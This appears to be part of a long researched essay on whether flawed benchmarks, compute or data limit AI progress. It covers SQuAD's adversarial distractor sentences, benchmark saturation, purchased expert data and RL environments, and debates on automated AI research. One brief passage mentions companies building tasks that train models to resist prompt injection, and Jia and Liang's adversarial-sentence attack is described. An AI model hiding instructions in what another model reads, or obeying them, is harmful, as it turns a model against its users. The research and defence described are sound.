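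A finite test can still be useful, just as a good opinion poll can measure the views of millions of people from a finite sample. The stronger part of the argument is about how GLUE's creators chose its nine tasks. A pollster knows which population the sample comes from, but nobody had defined the population of "language tasks" from which GLUE's were drawn, so it is unclear what the average score estimates. Raji and colleagues recommend tests of specific, well-defined tasks, along with methods that reveal how a system fails, such as error analysis and removing one component at a time.

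They also have chess as an example of a benchmark that steered research. In the 1960s, it led AI researchers to concentrate on deep tree search, because that won games, and to neglect other problems and approaches. Sutton counts search among AI's great successes, so whether chess was a bad target depends on what the neglected approaches would have produced, which nobody knows.

### A reading test with a shortcut

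SQuAD, a reading test from 2016, gives a model a short Wikipedia passage and a question about it. The model must pick out the words that answer the question, and its F1 score, from 0 to 100, measures how much those words overlap with the correct answer. In 2017 Robin Jia and Percy Liang wrote a simple program that added to each passage a sentence that resembled the question but had no bearing on the answer. Many of the best models then failed on questions that people could still answer.

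In *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, Bowman collected three models' scores on two versions of a test. In the harder version, the sentence added to the passage is the one, out of several, that confuses the model most, while in the easier version it is chosen at random.

| Version of the test | ReasoNet ensemble (2017) | BERT-Base (2018) | XLNet-Base (2019) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original SQuAD | 81 | 87 | 89 |
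| Easier version | 50 | 72 | 77 |
| Harder version | 39 | 64 | 69 |

ReasoNet lost more than half its score on the harder version. A likely reason is that it relied heavily on finding the part of the passage that shared the most words with the question. This shortcut works on ordinary SQuAD passages, where usually only one sentence matches, so researchers had little reason to look for a better method. The benchmark clearly lacked construct validity, since a model could score well without doing much of what people mean by reading.

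Between 2017 and 2019, the score on the original SQuAD rose by 8 points, while the score on the harder version rose by 30. Anyone who watched only the original would have overestimated the 2017 model and then missed most of the improvement that followed. That improvement came from first training BERT and XLNet on large amounts of general text, which takes more data and compute, and it did not require fixing SQuAD. The example is therefore much stronger evidence that benchmarks measure progress badly than that they hold it back. But training on more text only reduced the problem, since XLNet still lost 20 points to a sentence that would not mislead a careful person.

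### Old faults in newer benchmarks

These criticisms continued after the models of 2019. Gevers, De Marez and colleagues (2025), in *In Benchmarks We Trust ... Or Not?*, surveyed the known problems with benchmarks and the solutions researchers had suggested. They found that a typical solution addresses only a few of the problems. They wrote checklists for people who create benchmarks and for people who use them, and tested the checklists on SuperGLUE, WinoGrande (which tests common sense by asking what an ambiguous word refers to) and ARC-AGI (puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from a few coloured grids). They also suggested adding very small test suites for each real use of a model, since a good score on a general benchmark may be a poor guide to how well the model does a particular job.

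Many of the complaints are old. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology*, reviewed 257 papers published between 1981 and 2024 and sorted the concerns raised in them into 22 kinds. Papers from 1981 already criticized evaluations for having no clear scope and for leaving unstated whose goals they served. Dhar and colleagues found that some concerns had faded from the literature and that the checklists institutions give to authors omit many of them. They suspect that some of today's critics are repeating earlier work without realizing it.

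Their review can support either side. Perhaps the field would have advanced faster if it had acted on these criticisms the first time. But NLP systems improved enormously over those four decades even though the same faults kept recurring, so they cannot have stopped progress.

Saturation is easier to count. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, examined 60 text benchmarks and asked whether each could still tell the best five models apart. They take the gap between the first and fifth models' scores, s₁ and s₅, and divide it by an estimate of the random error in that gap:

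R = (s₁ − s₅) / √( [s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)] / √n )

where n is the number of test questions. The saturation index is then S = exp(−R²), which is close to 1 when the gap is small compared with the error. By this measure 29 of the 60 benchmarks had high or very high saturation, meaning an index of at least 0.7.

The count of 29 depends a lot on one choice in the formula. The ordinary calculation of random error divides by the number of questions, but Akhtar and colleagues divide by its square root so that a few enormous benchmarks do not dominate the results. For a test of 1,000 questions on which the best model scores 92% and the fifth-best 88%, their formula gives an index of about 0.75, which counts as high saturation. The ordinary formula gives almost zero, because a four-point gap on that many questions is unlikely to be chance. When they tried the ordinary formula on their data, only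 18% of benchmarks stayed in the same category, though the ranking by saturation hardly changed. The ranking is therefore more trustworthy than the count. Their finding that bigger tests are less saturated is also partly a result of the formula, since it includes the number of questions.

Of the benchmarks released in the previous two years, 43% were saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old, but the trend with age was not statistically significant. Keeping test questions secret did not seem to reduce saturation, but only four of the 60 benchmarks had secret questions. Benchmarks put together by experts were less saturated than others of a similar age.

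Saturation can also mean different things. As Akhtar and colleagues note, if the test is valid, it may simply mean that models have mastered the task. The index can even be high when the top five models all perform equally poorly. Scores may also stop rising because the test is faulty, as with SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software repairs. OpenAI found that many of the tasks models often failed had tests that rejected working solutions, and that scores increasingly reflected whether a model had seen the software projects in training. If a lab had used more compute to raise this score, part of the gain would have come from memorization.

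Saturated benchmarks make it hard for researchers to tell which of two ideas is better. But a benchmark that saturates within two years usually does so because models improved quickly, so its saturation is also evidence of rapid progress in the field.

### What researchers still count

Some NLP researchers still use metrics they have reason to distrust. *Order in the Evaluation Court* (2026) used language models to extract the evaluation methods from 14,171 papers at four NLP conferences between 2020 and 2025, then focused on papers about generating text. Of the machine translation papers, 87.4% used BLEU and about a quarter used human judges. BLEU counts the short word sequences that a translation shares with a reference translation, so a correct translation in different words can get a low score.

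Dialogue researchers have quickly adopted a different method, in which one language model marks another's answers. Over 40% of the dialogue papers used it in 2025. Fewer than 8% of papers explicitly compared these marks with human judgements, and those that did found only moderate or poor agreement. Human and model judges also often assess different things. Human judges of dialogue look at whether a reply is appropriate and natural, while model judges more often score helpfulness and harmlessness.

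The models used to label these papers also made mistakes. In a sample of 110 papers, their combined answer matched the human label 95% of the time on whether a paper used a model as a judge, but only about 75% of the time on whether it used automatic metrics. That is accurate enough to show a practice as common as using BLEU.

Antoine (2026) describes how such habits spread in *Evaluation and Assessment as Complementary Frameworks*. ROUGE, another metric that counts overlapping words, was made for short news summaries that copied most of their wording from the original. For these, a reference summary was a reasonable guide to what a good summary looked like. Researchers now also report ROUGE as evidence that a model's statements are true, although a false sentence can share nearly all its words with a true one.

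Antoine argues that the effect goes beyond individual papers. Work with results that can be compared numerically is easier to publish, so researchers choose problems that produce such results, or reshape problems to produce them. Antoine cites an estimate by Ehud Reiter, a specialist in text generation, that about 0.1% of papers in the ACL's archive evaluate real-world impact. Reiter's own work on a system that wrote personalized letters to smokers was an early exception. His team ran a clinical trial with over 2,500 participants to measure whether people who received these letters were more likely to quit than people who received a standard letter, which could not have been determined by comparing the system's letters with a reference letter.

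### Progress towards what

Schlangen (2020), in *Targeting the Benchmark*, described a common cycle in NLP research. One group publishes a language task with a dataset and argues that it is challenging. Other groups raise the score, then everyone moves on to another task. Researchers usually don't explain why this counts as progress, "and progress towards what".

What limits progress depends on what the field is for. Emily Bender, one of Raji's co-authors, argued in her 2024 presidential address to the ACL, *ACL Is Not an AI Conference*, that computational linguistics has its own questions, such as how languages differ and how they represent information. Every benchmark score could rise without helping researchers answer those questions.

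In the summary of his opening keynote at the ACL's 2026 meeting, published in Language Log's *Phil Resnik's ACL keynote*, Philip Resnik says the field is suffering from a "success catastrophe". He argues that since large language models became a commercial success, new methods have crowded out older knowledge, researchers have treated language mainly as a way of getting information in and out of AI systems, and preparing young people for industry jobs has displaced adding to human knowledge as a goal. He complains about the many submissions whose authors show they can use a language model to "move a score".

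Resnik also theorizes that the field does not correct itself because power is now concentrated and everyone has converged on methods that need enormous resources. Computational linguistics used to swing between approaches, for example from hand-written rules to statistics, but those swings have stopped. In this account, the success of compute-heavy methods partly explains the lack of direction. Resnik (2026) repeated the talk, *A New Balancing Act*, at the University of Maryland in September, and according to the announcement, much of it applied to AI research in general.

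Mark Liberman, the linguist who posted Resnik's summary, is less alarmed. He thinks the field has always had dominant fashions, with smaller communities working on other ideas, and that the next fashion usually grows from one of these. When a reader asked whether AI was a passing enthusiasm or a lasting change for linguistics, he answered "Why not both?" and pointed out that people had asked the same about statistical methods decades earlier.

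Liberman's optimism depends on the smaller communities surviving, which Reiter (2026) doubts in *I am worried by NLP research culture*. He has seen respected reviewers recommend rejecting papers only because they did not use neural networks, and PhD students have told him that they gave up promising ideas for that reason. Reiter considers NLP's research culture worse than in 1990, when he says people cared about findings. Now many need a certain number of conference papers to finish a PhD or get promoted, which encourages them to use poor datasets and chase leaderboards. In 2026 the ACL rejected 100 submissions without review because they contained made-up citations. The organization's growth adds to the pressure. It has become more than 30 times larger in two decades, according to the abstract of another keynote on the ACL (2026) programme.

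*Conference Report ACL 2025*, a blog post by the NLP researcher annefried (2025), describes the rejection of a paper from the author's own group. The paper presented a way to create training data for a difficult task, turning sentences into formal representations of their meaning, and the method clearly improved medium-sized models. Reviewers rejected it mainly because the resulting model scored 57%, while GPT-4o and DeepSeek scored about 61%. The author has an obvious interest in the decision but makes a fair point that other approaches deserve attention when the best system in the world gets 61% on a task.

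At the same conference, Ed Hovy compared papers that merely test whether the latest model can do some task to popcorn, which satisfies you for ten minutes and then leaves you empty. Such results become outdated when the next model comes out. Mirella Lapata called for a return to controlled experiments in which researchers know what the training data contained. Only the developers know that for the largest commercial models, and most university groups can't afford to train comparable ones.

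These are senior people's opinions about their own profession, supported by anecdotes, and people have always complained that standards are slipping. Still, these people come from several countries and broadly agree. They describe an academic field that has become worse at exploring, which matters a great deal if the goal is to understand language. The connection to the most capable AI systems is weaker, because a frontier lab doesn't need a conference reviewer's approval to try an idea. The labs would be harmed only if they later needed the ideas that students abandoned.

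### The same worry inside a frontier lab

Shunyu Yao made a version of this argument in *The Second Half*, published in April 2025, when he was a researcher at OpenAI. He divides the history of AI into two halves. In the first, he says, inventing methods was the hard part, and the people who did it got the rewards. By his count, the paper that introduced the Transformer, the design behind modern language models, had over 160,000 citations, while the report on the translation benchmark used to test it had about 1,300.

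Yao thinks this period has ended because there is now a working recipe: train a model on a huge amount of text, scale it up, let it reason before it acts, and then apply reinforcement learning. A new method might improve results on one task by 5%, while the next general model improves them by 30% without being designed for that task. Harder benchmarks don't change this, since models trained this way solve them too, and sooner each time. So he expects evaluation to become more important than training, and the difficult question to be what to train AI to do.

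Yao's main evidence is what he calls the utility problem. AI had beaten world champions at chess and Go and outscored most people in law exams, but as of early 2025 it had barely changed the economy. He blames this on differences between tests and real work. In most benchmarks the model receives a task and works alone until it finishes, whereas a customer service agent has to keep talking to the customer. Benchmarks also treat tasks as independent and average the results. A software engineer at Google gets faster as she becomes familiar with the company's code, but a test that starts afresh with each problem gives researchers no reason to build a model that learns this way.

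Yao co-authored SWE-bench and τ-bench, which simulates conversations with customers, so he had an interest in saying that evaluation matters. But he was also well placed to know what the recipe could do. He had helped develop OpenAI's agents, and by June 2026 he was chief AI scientist at Tencent, according to Tech Buzz China (2026).

Unlike the academic critics, he believes that chasing benchmarks worked for decades, and his recipe includes scale. He argues that a lab needs both a good target and the compute to reach it, and that good targets have become scarcer than compute. The economic evidence for this is fairly weak, because companies can take years to reorganize around a new technology even when it works. His example of the engineer is more convincing, because it identifies an ability that people want and that the usual test design cannot detect.

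### Successes the critics missed

Bowman's essay on underclaiming, revised in 2022, is a reply from inside the NLP community. He complained that researchers had started to understate what their systems could do. He had co-written one of the best-known criticisms of benchmarks a year earlier, and he had not changed his mind about them.

One cause is that research lags behind the newest models. Jia and Liang's result was about models from 2017, but years later researchers still cited it as a fact about current systems, without saying which models it concerned. Bowman looked at ten papers from a 2021 conference that analysed pretrained language models. None had studied a model released since the summer of 2019, and five had studied only BERT. On one test of common sense, BERT scored slightly below chance, while DeBERTa, a newer model that researchers could study with much the same tools, scored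 96%.

Tests made of questions that a model got wrong cause a similar confusion. Any model that makes mistakes will score zero on a test built from its own mistakes, however good it is. A low score on such a test is a poor measure of ability, yet Bowman found papers that cited these scores as evidence that language models don't understand negation, or don't understand language at all.

Bowman thought that exaggerated criticism would damage researchers' credibility. A company that can see its system working has no reason to trust someone who says it doesn't, and may then ignore the same person's accurate warnings about bias. He also pointed out that researchers with a false picture of their systems' weaknesses waste time on problems that have already been solved, so exaggerated criticism can misdirect research just as an inflated score can. Although Bowman is a leading critic of benchmarks,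 he partly supported the compute view, because he expected cheaper compute to keep improving language systems even if new ideas slowed down.

The most obvious objection to the benchmark view is that AI improved very quickly while its benchmarks stayed flawed. Antoine, who wants better evaluation, says that capabilities have advanced faster than the methods for testing them. AI as Normal Technology's *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities* describes how Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic used a group of Claude agents to write a C compiler (a program that translates source code into machine instructions) that could compile the Linux kernel. The trial had a sample size of one and no standard scoring, but it was still good evidence of an ability that no ordinary benchmark had been built to measure.

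Better tests might have made progress even faster, but anyone who thinks bad tests are the main limit has to explain why it was so fast. There are two likely reasons bad tests did less harm than the critics expected. First, a flawed benchmark can still rank methods in the right order, as the ImageNot experiment showed. Second, language-model developers could also measure progress by the loss in predicting the next token, which needs no human labels, covers whatever people write about, and is hard to game on text the model has not seen. Labs could make their models much better for years by lowering this loss, despite GLUE's flaws.

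That protection is weaker now that developers train models by reinforcement learning on tasks with automatic graders, because faults in the grader directly affect what the model learns. This training also makes progress depend on which tasks people know how to grade. A program can check software by running tests. Antoine gives an example that is harder to grade, in which a model reads a long financial document, chooses the most relevant figures and presents them as slides. Two equally competent experts might disagree about which figures matter and what a good chart looks like, and more chips would not resolve their disagreement.

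## The case that data is the main limit

Antoine's slides are hard to grade, and it is also hard for a model to learn to make them from examples, because the web has plenty of finished presentations but hardly any records of how someone made one. People who say that data limits AI progress now often mean gaps like this, whereas a few years ago they mostly meant that the supply of text was running out.

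In Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), Tom Davidson, whose 2023 forecasting model traced the gradual automation of work, separates three kinds of data shortage. In a shortage of quantity, a developer needs more of what it already has, such as encyclopaedia articles or coding tasks of the same difficulty. In a shortage of quality, it needs better examples of a skill its data already shows, such as an expert's step-by-step solutions to hard maths problems. In a shortage of coverage, the data doesn't show the skill at all. For example, a model may have seen thousands of finished financial spreadsheets without ever seeing an analyst build one.

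### How much text there is

The best-known estimate of the quantity of text comes from *Will we run out of data?* by Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022, revised 2024). They multiplied the roughly 250 billion web pages in Google's index by 7,000 bytes of plain text per page, then divided by four bytes per token. After allowing for the uncertainty in each number, they estimated that the indexed web holds 510 trillion tokens, with a range from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.

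Villalobos and colleagues estimated from filtering experiments that developers could train on only 10% to 40% of that text after removing duplicates. Training on the same text several times makes up for some of the loss. With both adjustments, they expected a usable stock of about 400 trillion tokens in 2028. One of the largest known datasets in 2024 had 15 trillion tokens, and datasets had been growing 2.4-fold a year. At that rate, a dataset of 15 trillion tokens would grow to about 500 trillion in four years. The researchers' median estimate for when a single training run would use the whole stock was therefore 2028, within a range of 2026 to 2032.

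*Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues, 2023) cited the first, more pessimistic version of the forecast as predicting that high-quality English text would run out by 2024. Models have improved a great deal since then, so either the text lasted longer than expected or running short of it mattered less.

Finding more text doesn't help for long when demand grows this fast. Villalobos and colleagues thought that private messages and closed social networks might hold another two quadrillion tokens, several times the indexed web. Using all of it would seriously violate privacy and postpone the shortage by only about a year and a half. Paying people to write wouldn't work either, because ten million people typing eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words a year but cost hundreds of billions of dollars in wages.

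Villalobos and colleagues expected developers to get around the shortage with text written by models, data from other fields, and training methods that need less data, and did not conclude that AI would stall. The outlook is much worse for smaller languages. Muennighoff and colleagues say that a filtered web collection has only around 100 million tokens for languages such as Basque, Punjabi and Slovenian, so developers who want a good model of one of these languages have been short of data from the start.

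### Making the same text go further

The simplest remedy is to train on the same text more than once. Muennighoff and colleagues trained over 400 models, the largest with about 9 billion parameters, and varied how many times each one trained on its data. In one comparison, two models with 8.7 billion parameters each trained on 178 billion tokens in total. The first used no text twice, while the second made four passes over 44 billion tokens. The second model's loss was only 0.5% higher.

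To describe the diminishing value of repetition, they replaced the amount of text in Hoffmann and colleagues' formula with an effective amount:

D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

U is the number of different tokens, and R is the number of times the model repeats them after the first pass. R* is a constant, found to be about 15, that measures how slowly repetition loses its value. The formula gives these values for a model of fixed size.

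| Passes through the text | Training compute | Equivalent amount of new text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1× | 1× |
| 4 | 4× | 3.7× |
| 16 | 16× | 10.5× |
| 40 | 40× | 14.9× |
| unlimited | unlimited | 16× |

The first few repetitions are nearly as good as new text, but after about 16 passes more compute achieves little. Even the values at the bottom of the table are too favourable, because the formula used by Muennighoff and colleagues cannot represent overfitting. With a lot of repetition, a model can start to memorize its training text and get worse at predicting anything else. They saw this in models trained for 44 passes.

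In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), Kim, Kotha and colleagues tested how well a developer could do with a fixed amount of text and no limit on compute. Their main experiments all used the same 200 million tokens from the web. With the usual training settings, a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million, and the best loss was 3.75.

They then increased weight decay, which keeps a model's parameters small and discourages memorization, to as much as 30 times its usual value. Larger models now did better than smaller ones, and the trend pointed to a loss of 3.43 for an infinitely large model. They also trained several models separately and averaged their predictions. Combining the two changes lowered the estimated limit to 3.17. The usual method would need 5.17 times as much text to match that.

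Averaging just five models with 1.4 billion parameters each worked as well as having 3.75 times the text. Developers don't have to keep running all the models. Kim and colleagues used eight small models to generate new text, mixed it with the original, and trained one small model on the mixture. That model kept 83% of the improvement. In a separate test on maths, eight models trained on 4 billion tokens scored slightly higher than one model trained on 73 billion. This comparison somewhat overstates the method's advantage, because the single model used older settings that Kim and colleagues had already improved on.

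Compute can replace some data, but it takes a lot of compute to do so. In one of Muennighoff and colleagues' experiments, getting the lowest loss from 100 million tokens took about 7,000 times the compute of an ordinary single pass. If datasets grow 2.4-fold a year, a fivefold saving in text would offset less than two years of growth. Frontier developers might not save that much, since Kim and colleagues' largest dataset had 1.6 billion tokens and frontier models train on at least ten thousand times more.

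Later work has tried to fit these cases into one theory. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) distinguishes training runs limited by compute, data or model size. *Practical Scaling Laws* (Bryant, 2026) adds the price of data. When data costs more, it makes more sense to buy less of it and repeat it more often. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) covers a situation that is probably more typical now, where general text is plentiful but specialized sources are scarce.

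Davidson thinks AI would have progressed faster in 2025 if there had been more good web text. Reinforcement learning made up for the shortage, but developers then needed graded tasks and expert demonstrations, which weren't freely available on the web.

### Buying demonstrations and practice tasks

AI companies buy many of these from specialist suppliers. One of the largest is Mercor, which hires contractors to help train models. Its gross revenue was $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70% more than in all of 2025, according to documents described by Weinberg and Hornstein in *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*. About 91% of the revenue came from companies that make large general-purpose models.

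The tasks are specific. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel describes suppliers advertising for people to turn old documents into polished Word files, lawyers to write realistic merger reports, and consultants to write up market research. Experts produce sample answers, explain how they reached them, and write the criteria for grading a model's attempts. Patel estimates that each skill takes at least hundreds of experts. OpenAI has reportedly paid former investment bankers to build financial models as demonstrations, which would fill the gap in Davidson's spreadsheet example.

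RL environments are expensive too. The people Barber and Denain interviewed mostly priced a task at $200 to $2,000, with a few complex software tasks at $20,000. A working copy of a website costs about $20,000, and SemiAnalysis reports that OpenAI has bought hundreds. A faithful copy of a product as complex as Slack can cost $300,000. Customers who want exclusive use pay four or five times as much.

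A task is also useful for only a limited time. Several of the interviewees wanted a model to succeed in at least 2% or 3% of its attempts, so that it has something to learn from. By the time it succeeds in about 70%, the developer might drop the task for harder ones. As models improve, developers need new tasks even for skills they have already covered.

In *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, Mechanize, a company that builds RL environments, estimates the compute cost of training on a single task. A model might make 64 attempts at a task and use 500,000 tokens in each, which would cost $480 at $15 per million tokens. If the developer uses the task in five training runs, the total is $2,400, more than most tasks cost to buy. Mechanize concludes that data and compute are complements, and that a lab with cheap, badly made tasks is wasting its chips. The company would like labs to pay more for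 tasks, but the argument is sound if its assumptions about usage are roughly right.

Labs spend billions of dollars a year on outside data and tens of billions on compute, according to Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*. The gap narrows if you include the staff time and compute that labs use to produce data themselves. By some guesses, that work takes about 20% of their compute. Labs may spend less on data because it matters less than compute, or because they cannot find enough good data to buy.

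Peter McIntyre, who runs the environment company Trajectory Labs, supports the second explanation. His company builds tasks that train models to resist prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the model reads. Designing these tasks requires people skilled at attacking AI systems, and he told Transformer that there are "only so many top red teamers in the world that you can hire". He sees similar shortages in many other fields and warns that anyone who expands too quickly will produce slop.

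One founder interviewed by Barber and Denain disagreed, saying that the hard part was managing experts and checking their work, not finding them. A researcher worried that contractors might secretly use a language model to do the job. Either way, doubling the budget would not quickly double the supply of good tasks. But suppliers benefit when customers believe good data is scarce, and Mercor's revenue in early 2026 was running at more than three times the 2025 rate, which suggests that supply can respond fairly well to money. Revenue reflects how much data labs were buying but doesn't measure its quality.

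Patel thinks data is the main cause of recent progress, partly because models anyone can download are only about four months behind the best commercial ones. Competitors can copy data by collecting a leading model's answers, but they can't copy its training methods this way, so he infers that data must matter more. This inference is weak on its own, because the answers also reflect the compute and methods that produced the leading model.

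### Ideas or data

Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist and a co-founder of the start-up Safe Superintelligence, agrees that the supply of training text is finite but thinks the deeper problem is a lack of ideas. In November 2025 he told Patel, in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, that AI had gone through an age of research from 2012 to 2020 and an age of scaling from 2020 to 2025. In the age of scaling, he said, companies had a recipe that reliably gave better results with more data and compute, so they all did the same thing. He said this left "more companies than ideas by quite a bit". He expected a hundredfold increase in scale to make a difference, but not to transform everything.

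Sutskever said that compute was the bottleneck in the 1990s, when people had good ideas but computers too small to prove them. He doubts that this is still true for most research. AlexNet used two GPUs, and no experiment in the paper that introduced the Transformer used more than 64. Patel objected that the Transformer became the standard design only after people had tested it with more and more compute. Sutskever agreed, and also accepted that more compute helps a company build the best system, especially when its competitors use the same methods.

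Sutskever thinks AI is missing an idea that would let models generalize as well as people do. He compared models to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorizes every technique. Another student practises for 100 hours, does nearly as well, and will probably have the better career. Sutskever suspects that labs make the problem worse by designing RL tasks to resemble the benchmarks they want to do well on, so that scores rise faster than usefulness. If he is right, weak benchmarks lead labs to buy the wrong training data.

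The Decoder's *Ilya Sutskever says a new learning paradigm is necessary* (2025) adds that he wrote two days later that scaling would continue to bring improvements, but "something important" would still be missing. His company had raised $3 billion to pursue new ideas with less compute than its larger competitors, so he had a commercial reason to think this approach could work. He declined to tell Patel what the ideas were.

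If data is the limit, a lab should be able to make its model much better by training it in the same way on more or better examples. If Sutskever is right, the lab needs so many examples only because its model learns badly, and buying more won't fix that. In practice, data and a better learning method can substitute for each other. A lab with expert demonstrations of every task people do would have little need for a better method, and a lab with a better method could do without most of the demonstrations. Which one is the main limit depends on which is harder to get, and nobody knows how hard it is to find a better method.

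### Can automated research get round the shortage?

Many forecasters expect AI to find the idea. In the scenario they discuss, AI systems take over AI research inside a lab's data centres and write better software for their successors. Each improvement arrives sooner than the last. They call this a software intelligence explosion because it could begin before anyone built many more chips.

Davidson found no data shortage that he thought severe enough to prevent it. Quantity should not be a problem, because researchers can reuse the same data across experiments. He takes quality more seriously. Labs now improve their data by copying what human experts can do. When AI surpasses the experts, it will have to make better examples itself, by thinking for longer or inventing harder problems, and this takes more compute.

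Coverage becomes a problem when AI invents new methods. Today's models learned about Transformers from millions of articles, tutorials and programs. If one of them invents a replacement, only a few papers will describe it, and the next model won't learn much from them. Davidson calls the extra effort needed to make up for this a "paradigm tax".

He argues that these problems would slow each step by about the same proportion, so progress would still accelerate. For example, if each step takes 50% longer, three improvements that would have taken 12, 6 and 3 months take 18, 9 and 4.5 months. He would be surprised if data shortages made the whole process take more than twice as long.

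This depends on the penalty staying roughly constant. If the steps took 1.5, 3 and 6 times as long, each would last 18 months and progress wouldn't accelerate. Davidson points out that data in many fields is already close to the level of top human experts, and that if progress there hasn't slowed, passing that level may have little effect. This is reasonable evidence about data quality, but not much evidence about methods nobody has invented yet.

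Davidson is less confident about the stage before the explosion. Labs have a huge amount of code to train on but few records of how a good researcher decides which experiment to run. He thinks a lack of data could significantly delay the automation of AI research if skills learned through reinforcement learning don't carry over well to new tasks.

Tom Reed, formerly of the Centre for the Governance of AI, doubts that automated AI research would soon produce an AI that is good at everything else. He argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) that AI becomes good at what it can practise, and that for most work the material to practise on doesn't exist. Code is unusual because the text is itself the product. For other jobs, the web mostly offers descriptions and advice, and Reed compares learning from these to training a chess program on commentary instead of games. Programmers share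 their code on GitHub, but Reed writes that "there is no Github for closing a Series B", a round of investment in a start-up.

Reed doesn't think simulations can fill the gap. Customers' purchases and voters' reactions depend on choices they haven't made yet, so even a very intelligent system has nothing to copy. A lab that writes its own tests might just make its AI better at passing them. He cites SWE-bench, where the software's maintainers would reject almost half the repairs that automatic graders accept. He therefore expects AI to learn most skills by working in the economy.

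Reed told Transformer he thinks that even if every employee at TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker, wore a camera and explained their work, the AI would need months of recordings before it could begin. He thinks the first attempt would then fail, and researchers would have to learn how to use this new kind of data. He expects delays like these to add several years.

Davidson has a similar plan but expects it to work much faster. If 1,000 people in each job recorded themselves for four months, an AI would have over 300 years of experience per job to learn from, or 640,000 hours at 160 working hours a month. Patel notes that millions of hours of demonstrations have not been enough to teach robots complex, open-ended tasks. Davidson's recordings would therefore fall short, at least for physical work, unless AI could already learn far more from each hour.

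Davidson and Reed also disagree about whether companies would hand over their data. Many companies think their data protects them from competitors, and software suppliers win their business by promising not to train on it. Davidson suggests that a lab could train a separate model for each company's exclusive use. He thinks that once one firm in a competitive industry agreed, the others would have to follow, and that AI could learn most of the work in such industries within a year of the software explosion. Reed thinks owners of this data have more bargaining power than they realize.

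### What a more efficient learner would still need

Much of this disagreement is about sample efficiency, or how little data a learner needs to acquire a skill. Patel estimates that a person hears and reads about 200 million tokens before adulthood, while frontier models train on tens to hundreds of trillions, at least 50,000 times as many. Kim and colleagues also used 200 million tokens, and their best method was only about five times as sample-efficient as the usual one.

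Larger models can only partly make up for a shortage of text. Patel calculates from Hoffmann and colleagues' formula that, to match the loss of a model that divides compute well between size and text, even an infinitely large model would need about a tenth as much text. With the corrected constants, it would need about a seventh. In the well-balanced model, limited size and limited text each add about the same amount to the loss. Infinite size removes the first amount, so the second can double without raising the total, which happens when the text shrinks to a seventh.

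Some people think the comparison between people and models is unfair because evolution has already done much of a person's training. Patel replies that the human genome holds about 3 gigabytes, too little to store anything like the terabytes of parameters in a frontier model. Sutskever accepts that evolution may explain why people see and move so well, but he argues that mathematics and programming are too recent for evolution to explain why people can learn them. If he is right, people show that a much better way of learning is possible.

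An algorithm that needed even a hundred times as much data as a person to learn the same thing would end the shortage of ordinary text. It would also reduce the shortage of experts, because a lab could teach an AI a skill with the help of a few experts instead of hundreds. But to become better than the best expert, the AI would still need a reliable way to check its answers, such as a proof checker or an experiment.

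The strongest objection about skills missing from the data comes from Reed, who argues that no gain in efficiency helps if there are no examples at all. But this is an obstacle only if the AI must learn the job before it starts. Sutskever imagines releasing something like a brilliant 15-year-old who knows little and learns each job by doing it. A new employee has no recordings of the job either, and usually becomes useful within months.

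Reed doubts that a lab could develop such a learner without a wide range of real problems to test it on. Davidson answers that learning methods transfer better than the skills they produce. A network trained to play chess can't play Go, but AlphaZero's method worked for both games, and the Transformer began with language and now works for images and sound. He proposes developing a learning algorithm on some digital tasks and testing it on very different ones, such as video games, accounting software and a few physical jobs. AlphaZero and the Transformer make transfer plausible, though human engineers adapted the Transformer to each new use and had plenty of data to do it with.

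Even a perfect learner would have to wait for some results. In another Dwarkesh Podcast essay, Patel cites trading profitably and helping a candidate win an election. A lab can restart a coding task thousands of times and compare the attempts, but it can't rerun an election to find out which decision mattered. A more efficient learner would need fewer elections, but each would take just as long. Self-driving cars have already taken decades, partly because safety concerns limited how fast developers could test them on real roads. According to Transformer, even people who expect rapid progress accept that some experiments can't be sped up, so an AI might have to wait 60 years to find out which drugs slow ageing.

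## What NLP researchers said in 2022, and how it has held up

People who write essays or talk on podcasts about the limits of AI may hold unusual views for their profession. The NLP Community Metasurvey provides some evidence, though now old, about more ordinary NLP researchers. A team from several universities and companies ran it in May and June 2022, about half a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2023) published the results in *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* One of the eleven authors, Samuel Bowman, had criticized both benchmarks and the researchers who understate what language models can do.

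### How the survey worked

Michael and colleagues wrote 32 statements about issues that NLP researchers often dispute in public, after testing drafts on about 26 people. Respondents could agree, weakly agree, weakly disagree or disagree. They had no neutral option and were told to pick a side even if they leaned only slightly. Those who couldn't pick a side could answer that they knew too little, that the question was ill-posed, or that they preferred not to say. Fewer than 20% gave one of these answers on each statement, and the published percentages exclude them. The percentages also count weak agreement as agreement, so they include some people who were nearly undecided.

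Respondents then guessed what percentage of their colleagues would agree with each statement, choosing one of five ranges from 0–20% to 80–100%. The idea came from two surveys of philosophers. Researchers who misjudge their colleagues can waste effort. A young researcher may avoid an important topic because she expects reviewers to dismiss it, and another may write pages defending a position that nearly everyone already accepts.

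Of the 480 people who completed the survey, the published results cover the 327 who had co-authored at least two papers at the ACL's main venues in the previous three years. The team counted 6,323 people who met that condition, so about 5% of them took part.

The 327 respondents were not a random 5%. Of them, 73% worked or studied in academia and 22% worked in industry. The United States had 58% of respondents but 35% of ACL members, while Asia and the Pacific had 8% and 26%. More than three quarters of respondents used Twitter to follow NLP research, and 37% had heard about the survey there. The team noticed the shortage of Asian respondents while the survey was running, so it posted the survey on the Chinese platform WeChat and emailed hundreds of prolific authors, but it got few replies from the region. It decided not to give those replies extra weight because they probably weren't typical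 either.

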